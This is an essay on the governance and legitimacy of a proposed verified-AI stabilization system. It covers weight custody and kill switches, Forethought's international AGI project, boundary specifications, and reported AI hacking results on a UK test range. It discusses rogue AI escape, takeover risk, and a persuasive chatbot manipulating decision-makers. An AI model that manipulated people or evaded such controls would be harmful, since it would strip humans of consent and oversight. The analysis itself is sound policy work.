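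The estimate of the danger is especially important because the possible losses are so large. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Almost any shutdown would seem proportionate to an expected loss of 80 million, and the coalition could choose whichever estimate justified what it already wanted to do. It should therefore have to publish its estimate and let outside experts challenge it.

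India should also have a chance to show that its programme is safe. If it produced a proof certificate for its own system, using a world model and specification that independent reviewers found at least as good as the coalition's, the coalition could hardly claim that it had to shut down that system for its own safety, and would be defending its monopoly if it insisted on doing so anyway.

Even a successful appeal to self-defence would not give the coalition a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between being justified in enforcing rules and giving others a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. Self-defence could justify stopping a dangerous project, but it would not oblige India to obey the coalition's next decision. If India reasonably believed that the coalition's system might malfunction or subjugate it, India would have a similar self-defence argument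 for disabling that system.

### What people would endorse on reflection

ARIA is now explicitly concerned with the legitimacy of specifications, and in its revised thesis of May 2026 it hopes they will be defensibly close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection". ARIA did not propose this standard as a licence to restrain countries, but it is a natural one to consider for a stabilization system because it refers to the people affected and not only to their governments. Those people could include citizens of autocracies, and perhaps future people.

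The standard is based on what people would endorse, so it tests hypothetical consent, and Dworkin's objection applies. If the coalition claimed that Indians would accept the limit after enough reflection, it would be overriding their parliament's actual decision with a prediction. That prediction would also depend on who chose the information and ran the discussions. Nor does reflection remove duress. A well-informed public might endorse a bad specification because it expected something worse if it refused.

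The test is more useful for rejecting specifications than for imposing them. If researchers brought together a representative group of Indians, gave them time and access to experts on both sides, and found that most still considered the limit unfair, that would be a good reason to change the specification. If most supported the limit, the coalition would have a reason to ask India's parliament to vote again, but it still would not have India's consent.

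Under either result, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that such decisions unavoidably involve values, and therefore need guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. They report that when European rules required makers of medical devices to reduce risk as far as possible without considering cost, some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. The makers still weighed cost against safety, but outsiders could no longer see how. The one-in-ten-thousand figure in Dalrymple's example specification would similarly need a public justification that explains why it was not higher or lower.

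In its revised thesis, ARIA relies on more than hypothetical endorsement. It also wants the institutions that use verified systems to have the legitimacy and accountability to act on them, and it asks how people could continue to contest these technologies after deployment. For India, contesting them would mean being able to present new evidence, appeal against a shutdown and have the limit changed. Indians could then correct the coalition's prediction of what they would endorse, provided the system's operator had to comply with successful appeals.

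## Who would authorize and operate the system

Control of a stabilization system consists of at least seven powers, and a different party could hold each one. For example, if the coalition had shut down India's data centres, an independent panel might uphold India's appeal and order the coalition to switch them back on. The data centres could still stay off, because engineers would have to carry out the order, and they answer to whoever employs them.

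### Seven powers

The AI side of davidad's plan already separates roles. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argued against merging planning, decisions, execution, reporting and auditing into a single opaque process, which he thought would have drawbacks and only appear simpler. He defined these roles independently of the systems that fill them, so the same division can apply to the people in charge.

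| Power | Who would hold it in davidad's plan | What the holder could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Convening the bargaining | The founding coalition | Leave a country off the list of stakeholders |
| Writing the specification | The stakeholders, with AI help | Permit a harm by leaving it out |
| Approving the world model | The stakeholders, or experts they defer to | Hide a harm by describing the world wrongly |
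| Voting on deployment | The stakeholders | Accept or reject a policy |
| Holding the model weights and hardware | Nobody named | Refuse to run the chosen policy, or run another |
| Daily operation | The high-level policy, under unnamed operators | Decide how strictly to apply the rules |
| Switching the system off | Nobody named | Leave everyone unprotected, or threaten to |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who copies them has the AI.

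Approving the world model can settle political questions, though it looks like the most technical of these jobs. If the model wrongly implies that no hospital depends on a certain data centre, the checker will accept a policy that switches the data centre off, however strictly the specification protects patients. davidad wanted software to record which stakeholders had reviewed each part of the model, where they deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree. That would help people trace a mistake. But a small country with few AI experts would have to defer on nearly everything, probably to reviewers from the countries that built the system.

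### Custody without a vote

Suppose 150 states approve a policy with 90% of the votes. The only trained copy of the system is in a Nevada data centre that belongs to a cloud company, which has no vote. Its managers dislike the policy because it would limit their customers' training runs. If they refuse to load it, the vote has no effect. They could also load an earlier policy that the stakeholders rejected. A proof certificate would not stop them, because it proves what a policy would do without showing which policy is running.

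The US government would not need to win the vote either. It could send federal agents to the building and give the managers orders. The other states could protest, impose sanctions or start building a replacement, but these would take time, and the system would keep running in the meantime.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organization Forethought, proposes one way to divide custody, through a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite consortium. The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other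 founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, in case the United States seized the data centres once AGI existed.

This is much safer than leaving everything in Nevada, but it has gaps. Six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights regardless of how the wider membership voted, and any four could block their use. Running an AI normally means decrypting its weights inside the machine, and a host government guarding the building might then be able to copy them. It might also find the kill switch and disconnect it.

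If each leader could use a kill switch alone, a single country such as New Zealand could shut down the world's protection against rogue AI, or extract concessions by threatening to. Requiring two or three governments to act together would make this less likely, but would also slow an emergency shutdown.

### The founding coalition

Somebody has to act before there is agreement on who should hold any of these powers. In davidad's plan, the founding coalition might set the first time limit on the high-level policy by weighing the harm of locking in certain arrangements for decades against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. The coalition would be making a major political decision before anyone had authorized it to do so.

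Besides the time limit, the coalition would decide whom to invite, how to weight their votes, what the first voting rule is and where to put the hardware. It could not settle these by a vote of the stakeholders, because it would not yet have decided who they were. If it held a preliminary vote to choose the stakeholders, it would still have to decide who could vote in it.

Every institution starts without a wider mandate, and often this does no harm. A coalition of countries could pool money for research on verified AI without outsiders' permission, because the research would bind nobody else. It would need authority over others only when it deployed a system that restrains them. In principle, it could build the system first and obtain a wider mandate later. But by then it would have the weights and the hardware, and the states it invited would know that it could go ahead without them.

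The founders could make their early choices temporary. Kolly and Segerie described a much shorter time limit than davidad's, for example a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow AI systems beneath it. A one-week limit would give the stakeholders more than a thousand chances to stop the system over twenty years, while a twenty-year limit would give them none until the end. But if the system were the only thing holding back a rogue AI, the stakeholders would renew it even if they disliked how the founders ran it.

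Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary. It calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would start with 52%. If the permanent arrangements had to pass under the same rule, the United States could block them and keep the temporary ones indefinitely. Temporary arrangements would help outsiders much more if the founders' special rights ended automatically.

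### The plan's answers

davidad's answer to the question of who would build the system was an international consortium. He expected the different parts of the architecture to suit the strengths of different AI laboratories. To him this made a programme shared by many companies and countries, in the style of Apollo or the International Space Station, more natural than a Manhattan Project built around a single artefact.

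Thousands of companies worked on Apollo, but one government agency, NASA, commanded it. On the International Space Station, by contrast, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it supplies. A consortium run like Apollo could spread the work over twenty countries and still leave one of them in charge. The system's architecture makes this arrangement more likely, because its parts combine into a single high-level policy that has to run somewhere.

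Kolly and Segerie suggested deploying several policies that must agree before the system acts, as aircraft use triple-redundant computers. This safeguard could divide the system's operation among several parties, as well as its construction. If Britain, India and Brazil each hosted one policy, no single host could make the system act. If all three had to agree, any of them could stop it from acting, so the designers would again have to choose between preventing abuse and responding reliably in an emergency.

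The citizens' assemblies or elected representatives that davidad suggested as stakeholders would be well suited to hold the vote and make some of the choices in the specification, since their members answer to the public or resemble it. They would be poor at supervising daily operation. A citizens' assembly usually meets for a few months and then disbands, and its members would depend on technical staff to tell them whether the operators had followed their decisions. The assembly would need its own permanent inspectors with access to the hardware.

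### The organization ARIA meant to fund

ARIA came closer than anyone to setting up an institution for this kind of work, though the institution was meant for a research programme, not a stabilization system. In his first thesis, Dalrymple planned to put all the programme's machine-learning work in a single British institution with world-class cybersecurity. A diverse board would decide what to publish or release, and its sole mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

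He wanted the modelling language and proof checker to be open source, but the machine learning to be secret. If the work succeeded, it would make accidents less likely, but it would also make misuse easier, because people could use the same methods to make an AI reliably pursue a harmful goal. The institution would therefore use strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about staff devices to protect its model weights and even most of its concrete ideas for algorithms.

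Dalrymple also recognized that a method for making AI obey any specification might be used with specifications written without proper input from the people affected. To reduce this risk, he planned a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes in which diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each new deployment, release or publication could go ahead.

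In April 2025, Dalrymple opened the competition to run the institution. Up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and one non-profit would then receive £18 million. For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. A company could set up an affiliated non-profit, but only with a separate board and legal structure.

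ARIA said it did not know what the best governance structure was, so it required the applicants to explain how they would choose and replace board members and make features such as non-profit status as hard as possible to change. They also had to explain how they would keep inventions from leaving through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence, and how they would obtain enough computing power without compromising their independence. At least £3.6 million had to come from other funders.

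These were the right questions, because an organization can abandon its mission without anyone breaking a rule. But under the plan, the same organization would have trained the AI, guarded the weights, decided on releases and, from 2027, maintained the programme's software, including the proof checker that checked its work. Open code would have reduced the danger by letting outsiders inspect the checker, but it would not have given them a vote in the organization's decisions. The 2024 thesis had described stakeholder groups making go/no-go decisions, whereas under the 2025 call, outside teams would develop methods of deliberation and test the organization's own decision process for weaknesses.

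The organization's board was to act in the service of humanity, but applicants also had to show how the organization would remain an asset to the United Kingdom and keep most of its research there. These UK requirements are reasonable for a public funder supporting work on electricity grids, but they would have given one country physical custody of a stabilization system.

ARIA cancelled the competition before this arrangement could be tested. Dalrymple explained why in an interview that ARIA published in November 2025. He had told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose no winner, since general AI progress had made a dedicated team less valuable. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. ARIA would instead release its tools as open source for leading AI companies to use. This may well have been the best use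 of the money, but it left the most capable models with the kind of companies that ARIA had barred from hosting the work.

### A company

The table compares a company with three other candidates for running a stabilization system.

| | Mandate | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | From its owners | High | Good against rivals, weaker against states | To owners, and to courts and regulators at home |
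| One government | From its own citizens, if they elect it | High | Strongest | To its own voters and courts |
| Alliance | From the citizens of several countries | Medium | Weaker, because more people have access | Members can check one another |
| Treaty body | Broadest, but partly from autocracies | Low | Weakest | To member states, often through diplomats |

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later became scientific director of ARIA's programme, argued against relying on a company. He accepted that a company could probably raise money faster. But he argued that its investors would want growing revenue, so it would keep important discoveries from competitors and might sacrifice some safety. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

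Anthropic, a leading AI company, has tried to limit its investors' influence through arrangements set out in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock-market listing. The public can buy only one of its five classes of common stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

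Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust, even though it looks like an independent check. The trust would run the company once enough founders had left, and he thought it was more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

This structure partly answers Bengio, because impatient shareholders cannot force the founders to put profit first, but it does not give the founders a public mandate. If Anthropic operated a stabilization system, seven unelected people would have the decisive vote on most shareholder matters, and India could not vote them out or buy enough shares to outvote them.

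*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for governments to have the power to block or reverse the deployment of powerful models. Independent assessors would judge whether a model posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could speed up the other three. This would separate the power to build a model from the power to deploy it, though the veto would presumably belong to the company's own government.

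### One government

An elected government has a mandate that a company lacks, and it has soldiers, courts and experience of keeping secrets. It could probably set up a stabilization system faster than any group of governments. Bengio objected that a single government might use the technology to dominate other countries militarily or economically, or to suppress its opponents at home. Even a well-behaved democratic government would be a risky sole custodian, because an unusual political event could cripple the country's democracy while the government controlled the most advanced AI.

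Forethought also preferred an international project to one run by the United States alone, mainly because it would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, but also because it would be more legitimate. However, it warned that more bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or cause incompetent decisions that led to an AI takeover, and that more participants would make the model weights harder to secure.

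### An alliance

Bengio's alternative was a network of laboratories in several democracies, with the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AI. The laboratories would be independent non-profits with mostly public funding. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. They would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities secret. They would pass on any safe and useful applications they found, such as new medicines, to universities and industry.

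An umbrella organization would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would also work with a globally representative body that would set safety rules for every country, including autocracies and countries outside the network. Bengio hoped that a link to an institution such as the United Nations would keep a few rich countries from holding all the power at the expense of the Global South.

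This design does not depend on any single laboratory. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory created a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable strength to resist it. This is a better safeguard than a kill switch in a building that someone else guards. But it works only if defence is about as easy as attack, since equally capable AIs could not protect people from a rogue that released a pandemic before they noticed. The design also puts copies of the most dangerous technology in several countries, and a spy could steal any one of those copies.

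*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) distinguishes three dangers: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Here, reducing one danger can increase another. Adding laboratories, for example, reduces the concentration of power but creates more places from which a weak actor could obtain a model.

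Secrecy is the other weak point. Bengio wanted the laboratories to serve democracy, and in a summary of the proposal asked for "internationally and democratically mandated governance mechanisms". But voters can't judge methods they aren't allowed to see. Parliaments could appoint inspectors with security clearance, as some do for intelligence agencies, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors.

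Forethought's alliance would be much more centralized. Its members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

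The other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else together would have only 48%. It might also be able to pass the first two-thirds test on its own. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and those shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68%. The only real limit would then be the requirement that five other founders agree.

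Forethought acknowledged that such a small group of founders was unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thought it might be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Cutting off trade is gentler than shutting down their data centres, and the terms give outsiders a reason to cooperate, but the members alone would decide who was in good standing.

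### A treaty body

A body open to every country would have the broadest mandate. Forethought considered a project led by the United Nations (UN) more legitimate than its own proposal and more likely to include China, which would reduce the risk of a race or a war. It rejected the idea as less feasible because a UN project would require more concessions to authoritarian countries and could stall in the Security Council. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed at the UN.

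A treaty body needs far less secrecy if it doesn't operate a powerful AI. The agreement that Scher and colleagues designed would halt dangerous AI development while preserving access to current, safe applications. Its staff would have to monitor computing power and research, but would have no superhuman system to guard. Such a body could set limits and hear appeals while someone else ran the stabilization system.

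Verified AI would also make it less of a problem that governments decide slowly. If a rogue AI escaped, 150 governments would not have time to debate a response, but the system could act immediately within a specification they had agreed on years earlier. This works only for dangers the governments foresaw. For anything else, someone on duty would need emergency powers, and the governing body would have to be able to review and reverse that person's actions.

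Dividing the powers among several candidates therefore seems better than giving one candidate every power. Non-profit laboratories could build the system, a group of states from different alliances could hold the keys and kill switches, and a treaty body could approve the specification and rule on appeals. India would still be subject to rules it had rejected, but no single rival could apply those rules to India at will. The arrangement would take a long time to set up, and nobody has started building it.

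### Human control in late 2026

Governments have at least started to discuss the principle. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what "we" want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good that bad actors cannot use.

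The government's AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham on the risks and warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This warning supports the case for stronger guarantees, but the compact would not create an authority to run a stabilization system. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) also points out that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

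Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. Several G20 members lack such a government, and most countries are not members. Kenya, for instance, takes part only through the African Union. The first guardrail, that AI should do what "we" want, does not specify whether "we" includes Kenyans.

A stabilization system would make it harder to judge whether humans are in control. An AI that decides which of India's data centres may stay on would be exercising a power that normally belongs to a government, even though its operators could describe stopping dangerous training runs as a limited task set by people, with a written specification and a time limit. For humans to be in control, a person would need the authority and the time to overrule the AI, and Indians would have reason to care which country that person worked for.

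## Strengthening defences versus stopping others by force

How much authority a stabilization system needs depends on what it does to people who have not agreed to it. India would have little reason to care which government employed the operators if the system only helped India protect its own computers, but it would have good reason to care if the system decided which Indian data centres could stay on.

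### Five uses of a verified system

The table orders five possible uses by how they treat a country that refuses to take part.

| Use | Example | What happens to a country that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software that anyone may adopt | A free firewall with a published proof | Nothing, but it remains exposed |
| Protection of shared infrastructure | Internet exchanges that drop unsigned traffic | It has to follow the new rules or lose the connection |
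| Monitoring of computing hardware | Chips that report large training runs | Others learn what it is doing |
| Remote shutdown | Code that disables a data centre | It loses the use of its own machines |
| Physical force | Drones that destroy a data centre | It loses the machines, and people may die |

The order does not reflect how much each use changes the world. A free firewall could matter far more than a drone strike on one building. The order is also only a rough guide to harm. Disabling a data centre remotely seems less harmful than bombing it, but patients could die either way if it hosts a hospital's records.

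Measures that protect shared infrastructure can also give whoever runs them power over others. If internet exchanges dropped unsigned traffic, someone would have to decide who gets a signature, and a Kenyan hospital without one would go offline. Monitoring doesn't shut down any machines, but it produces a list of the world's large training runs that could be used to choose targets.

### Nanobots and the persuasive chatbot

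Kolly and Segerie gave two examples of a pivotal process, nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot, but did not explain what either would do. Nanobots that destroyed viruses in the air would protect something everyone shares. Nanobots that reported on computer chips would be a form of monitoring, and nanobots that disabled the chips would be physical force. But "everywhere" includes the laboratories and homes of people who said no, so even harmless nanobots would enter without permission. Whoever controlled the nanobots might also be able to change what they do later. For these reasons, the nanobots belong near the bottom of the table.

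The chatbot breaks nothing, and persuasion usually respects people because it gives them reasons they can examine and reject. But to end the acute risk period, it would have to change the minds of the people most determined to refuse, such as the head of a rival laboratory or most of India's parliament. A chatbot that used only good arguments would fail whenever it argued for something false. If it could convince people of false conclusions as easily as true ones, their agreement would be no evidence that it was right, and they would have no more control over the result than if someone had switched off their computers.

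Mass persuasion of this kind should be classed with remote shutdown as a use of force. Dalrymple himself listed AI that can make people adopt its goals among the dangers a stabilization system should prevent, and Critch counted an AI-generated media campaign against a competitor as a forcible method. In one respect persuasion is worse than a shutdown. Indians could still protest and appeal if their data centres were shut down, but nobody would object if the chatbot had persuaded them, and the stakeholders' vote would record an agreement that the system had produced.

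A public health campaign is not coercive in this way, because people know who is behind it, hear from its critics and can ignore it. A chatbot that identified its sponsor, relied on published evidence and was equally available to the other side would be much easier to justify, but also less likely to persuade everyone who mattered.

### Boundaries as a safety specification

Dalrymple hoped the safety specification could limit such uses without having to formalize all of human morality. He wanted it to forbid the AI from crossing the boundaries of individuals and perhaps of groups. In the online dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he said his ultimate goal was to formalize rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

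He credited the mathematics to Critch, whose post *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from everything outside it. For a person, one can write the condition as follows:

```
I(V′ ; E | V, A, P) = 0
```

V is the state of things inside her, V′ is that state a moment later, P is what reaches her through her senses, A is what she does, and E is the rest of the world. I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one thing from another. The equation means that anyone who already knows V, A and P learns nothing more about what will happen inside her by looking at the rest of the world. A bullet breaks the condition because it changes her organs without going through her senses.

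*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. It adds that real blankets leak. Airborne viruses, for instance, affect people in ways they cannot control. A usable specification would therefore have to set a maximum amount of leakage, and someone would have to choose it.

This approach explains why, according to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple thought the system probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer, but could be used to stop them dying of violence or pandemics. The system can intercept weapons and viruses before they cross the boundary, but it would have to cross the boundary itself to remove a tumour growing inside.

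In the dialogue, Dalrymple gave the example of a patient who consents to surgery. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation unless it had what he called "boundary protocols", which would let people permit a crossing. He thought Critch's vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own approach if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. The theory could describe a boundary but still lacked a formal account of consent. Vaccines, unlike air filters, go through the skin, so the same difficulty arises in defending against pandemics.

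The equation would also register no infiltration by the persuasive chatbot, because everything the chatbot does reaches people through their eyes and ears, which the equation treats as the proper way in. Dalrymple's questioner in the dialogue noticed a related problem. If someone could simulate a person's brain from a detailed scan, that person would no longer be sovereign from the simulator's point of view, and the idea of a boundary would no longer work. Dalrymple's rule against disrespecting autonomy would cover manipulation, but somebody would have to define manipulation separately.

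Boundaries are even harder to define for groups. Dalrymple agreed, as a first approximation, that they might extend to nations and institutions. A commenter pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on law and custom, and suggested building systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. That would be practical, but existing disputes would carry over. For example, India, Pakistan and China draw the borders of Kashmir differently, so a system that protected national boundaries would have to choose which version to use.

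### A dangerous training run in another country

Suppose an Indian company starts a training run, and the coalition uses its world model to estimate a one-in-ten chance that the run will produce an AI that escapes and kills millions of people. If the coalition shuts down the chips from abroad during training, before any AI has escaped, it crosses the company's boundary and India's, although the company has not yet crossed anyone's.

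If the AI later escapes and starts breaking into Kenyan hospitals' computers, it does cross boundaries. Kenya can block the attack at the edge of its own network without touching anything in India. Switching the AI off at its source would still mean entering an Indian data centre, though now in response to an attack in progress.

The shutdown therefore crosses a boundary in either case. It may also defend one, and the argument that it does is stronger the more likely and imminent the attack is. But the equation measures only influence, so it cannot be used to distinguish an attacker from a defender. People would have to add a rule about who moved first, or about how probable a threat must be before anyone may act on it.

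They would also have to choose between two kinds of rule that the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint would forbid the AI to cross any boundary, while a goal would require it to minimize the total number of crossings by anyone. The goal would permit the shutdown, but also much else, such as locking up everyone the model rates as likely to commit murder.

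Dalrymple's example specification works like a side constraint. Suppose the shutdown has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a hospital patient who would otherwise have lived. That is ten times the permitted risk, so the specification forbids the shutdown, even if the training run has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A system under this specification could distribute firewalls, but it would probably need an exception to stop the Indian company, and whoever wrote that exception would decide when the system may use force.

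### ARIA's turn towards resilience

ARIA's programme has avoided this decision by moving towards the top of the table. When the agency cancelled its £18 million competition in November 2025, it put the money into open-source tools for modelling and proof. In an ARIA interview that month, Dalrymple said his leading idea for demonstrating these tools was a formally verified firewall to secure point-to-point connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections but now use the internet, which exposes them to attack. A water company could install the firewall without anyone else's permission, and its only effect on outsiders would be to close off a way to break in.

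Dalrymple's reasons were mostly about time. If AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner. Researchers also get feedback much faster in information technology than in other fields.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as electricity grids and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA explained on its programme page that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original thesis aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. But an agreement among leading laboratories cannot restrain someone who downloads a dangerous model and runs it at home, so defenders have to assume that attackers will have such models.

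The other reason for the turn towards resilience was that hopes of such a consensus were fading. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann chose cybersecurity as the initial focus because the need is urgent and AI could greatly expand what people can verify. ARIA is now offering £20 million, according to its *funding opportunities* page. Three to six "blue teams" will each get roughly £2.5–3.5 million to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and the programme will test their work in coordinated red-team exercises, in which experts try to break in.

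The new direction makes the programme far easier to defend against the charge of acting unilaterally, but it leaves others to deal with a developer who refuses to stop.

### HACMS and seL4

Dalrymple and Ammann both cited HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) as evidence that verified software works. This programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to make vehicles secure against remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's design and results. Kathleen Fisher led the programme and is now ARIA's chief executive, so neither DARPA nor ARIA is a neutral judge of it, but the tests were demanding.

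The programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight, set it to ignore its operator's commands and crashed the operator's computer.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the new software was memory-safe and would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team was given another six weeks and full access to the code, but could not break in wirelessly.

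Few organizations can replace all their software, so in the next, harder test the researchers added an unverified camera application running on Linux and separated it from the flight controls with seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. They did the same on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. This time the red team started inside the Linux section with full administrator rights, but it couldn't get out or interfere with either vehicle's flight. In one test it attacked from on board the quadcopter in mid-air and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

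In the last phase, the researchers added a verified "geofence" that overrides other software to keep a vehicle within a permitted area. Malware could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

These results are strong evidence that a small verified core can protect a system full of ordinary software. Fisher and colleagues compared this to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. But the results apply only to the attacks the tests allowed. The red team could not touch the hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct, and the proofs did not protect against jamming. The red team was also made up of people with six weeks, so the results don't show whether the system would withstand thousands of AI agents working for a year.

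The other obstacle has been the labour that proofs require. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and building it took two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven, not counting nine spent on research and tools. At that rate, a system of ten million lines would need 11,000 person-years of proof. Ammann's programme is a bet that AI can do most of this work. Performance is less of a problem, since seL4 took 227 processor cycles on a standard test of communication between programs, compared with 206 for an unverified rival.

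### Attackers in late 2026

The case for hurrying became much stronger on December 1, 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest test of AI hacking. The test simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

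AISI built the Zero Energy network with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network had separate sections for corporate work, management and research, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and ran automated protection on its machines. Each AI model started on a computer with network access but no login. It was told only to obtain the scrambled administrator password for the research section, which would give it control there. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

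OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer.

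The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and one of Windows' main password protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Zero Energy ran on ordinary software, so the result shows that AI can defeat good conventional security, but not that it could defeat seL4. The router also shows a limit of verification. A proof that every component is correct would not have revealed that someone had connected them wrongly, unless it covered the configuration of the whole network.

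In September, an NCSC official warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the new capabilities (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

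Defenders benefit from AI too. The head of the NCSC noted in a speech that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). But patches protect only the users who install them. Much of the present danger comes from old weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for years, and they could fix many of these without any proofs. Verified software will matter more as attackers follow the Astra models in finding weaknesses that nobody knew about.

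### Whether defence needs anyone's consent

Purely defensive uses of AI usually need nobody's permission when they protect a hospital or a water company. If India secures its hospitals, for example, Pakistan usually has no right to complain that it can no longer break in. Between armed rivals, however, one side's protection can put the other in danger.

Measures that a state takes to make itself safer can make other states less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because each feared what the other might do if it no longer had to worry about retaliation.

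The same logic applies to verified software. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by crippling a rival's power grid and loses 50 if the rival cripples its grid in retaliation. Suppose also that either attack succeeds 90% of the time without verified defences and 5% of the time with them.

| Who has verified defences | Expected gain from attacking | Expected cost of retaliation | Net result for the attacker |
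|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 9 | 45 | −36 |
| The attacker only | 9 | 2.5 | +6.5 |
| Both sides | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

When neither side has defences, fear of retaliation keeps the peace. If only one side has them, that side can gain by attacking, even though nobody has built a new weapon. If both have them, attacking is pointless again. A country that expects its rival to complete its defences first also has a reason to attack before they are ready.

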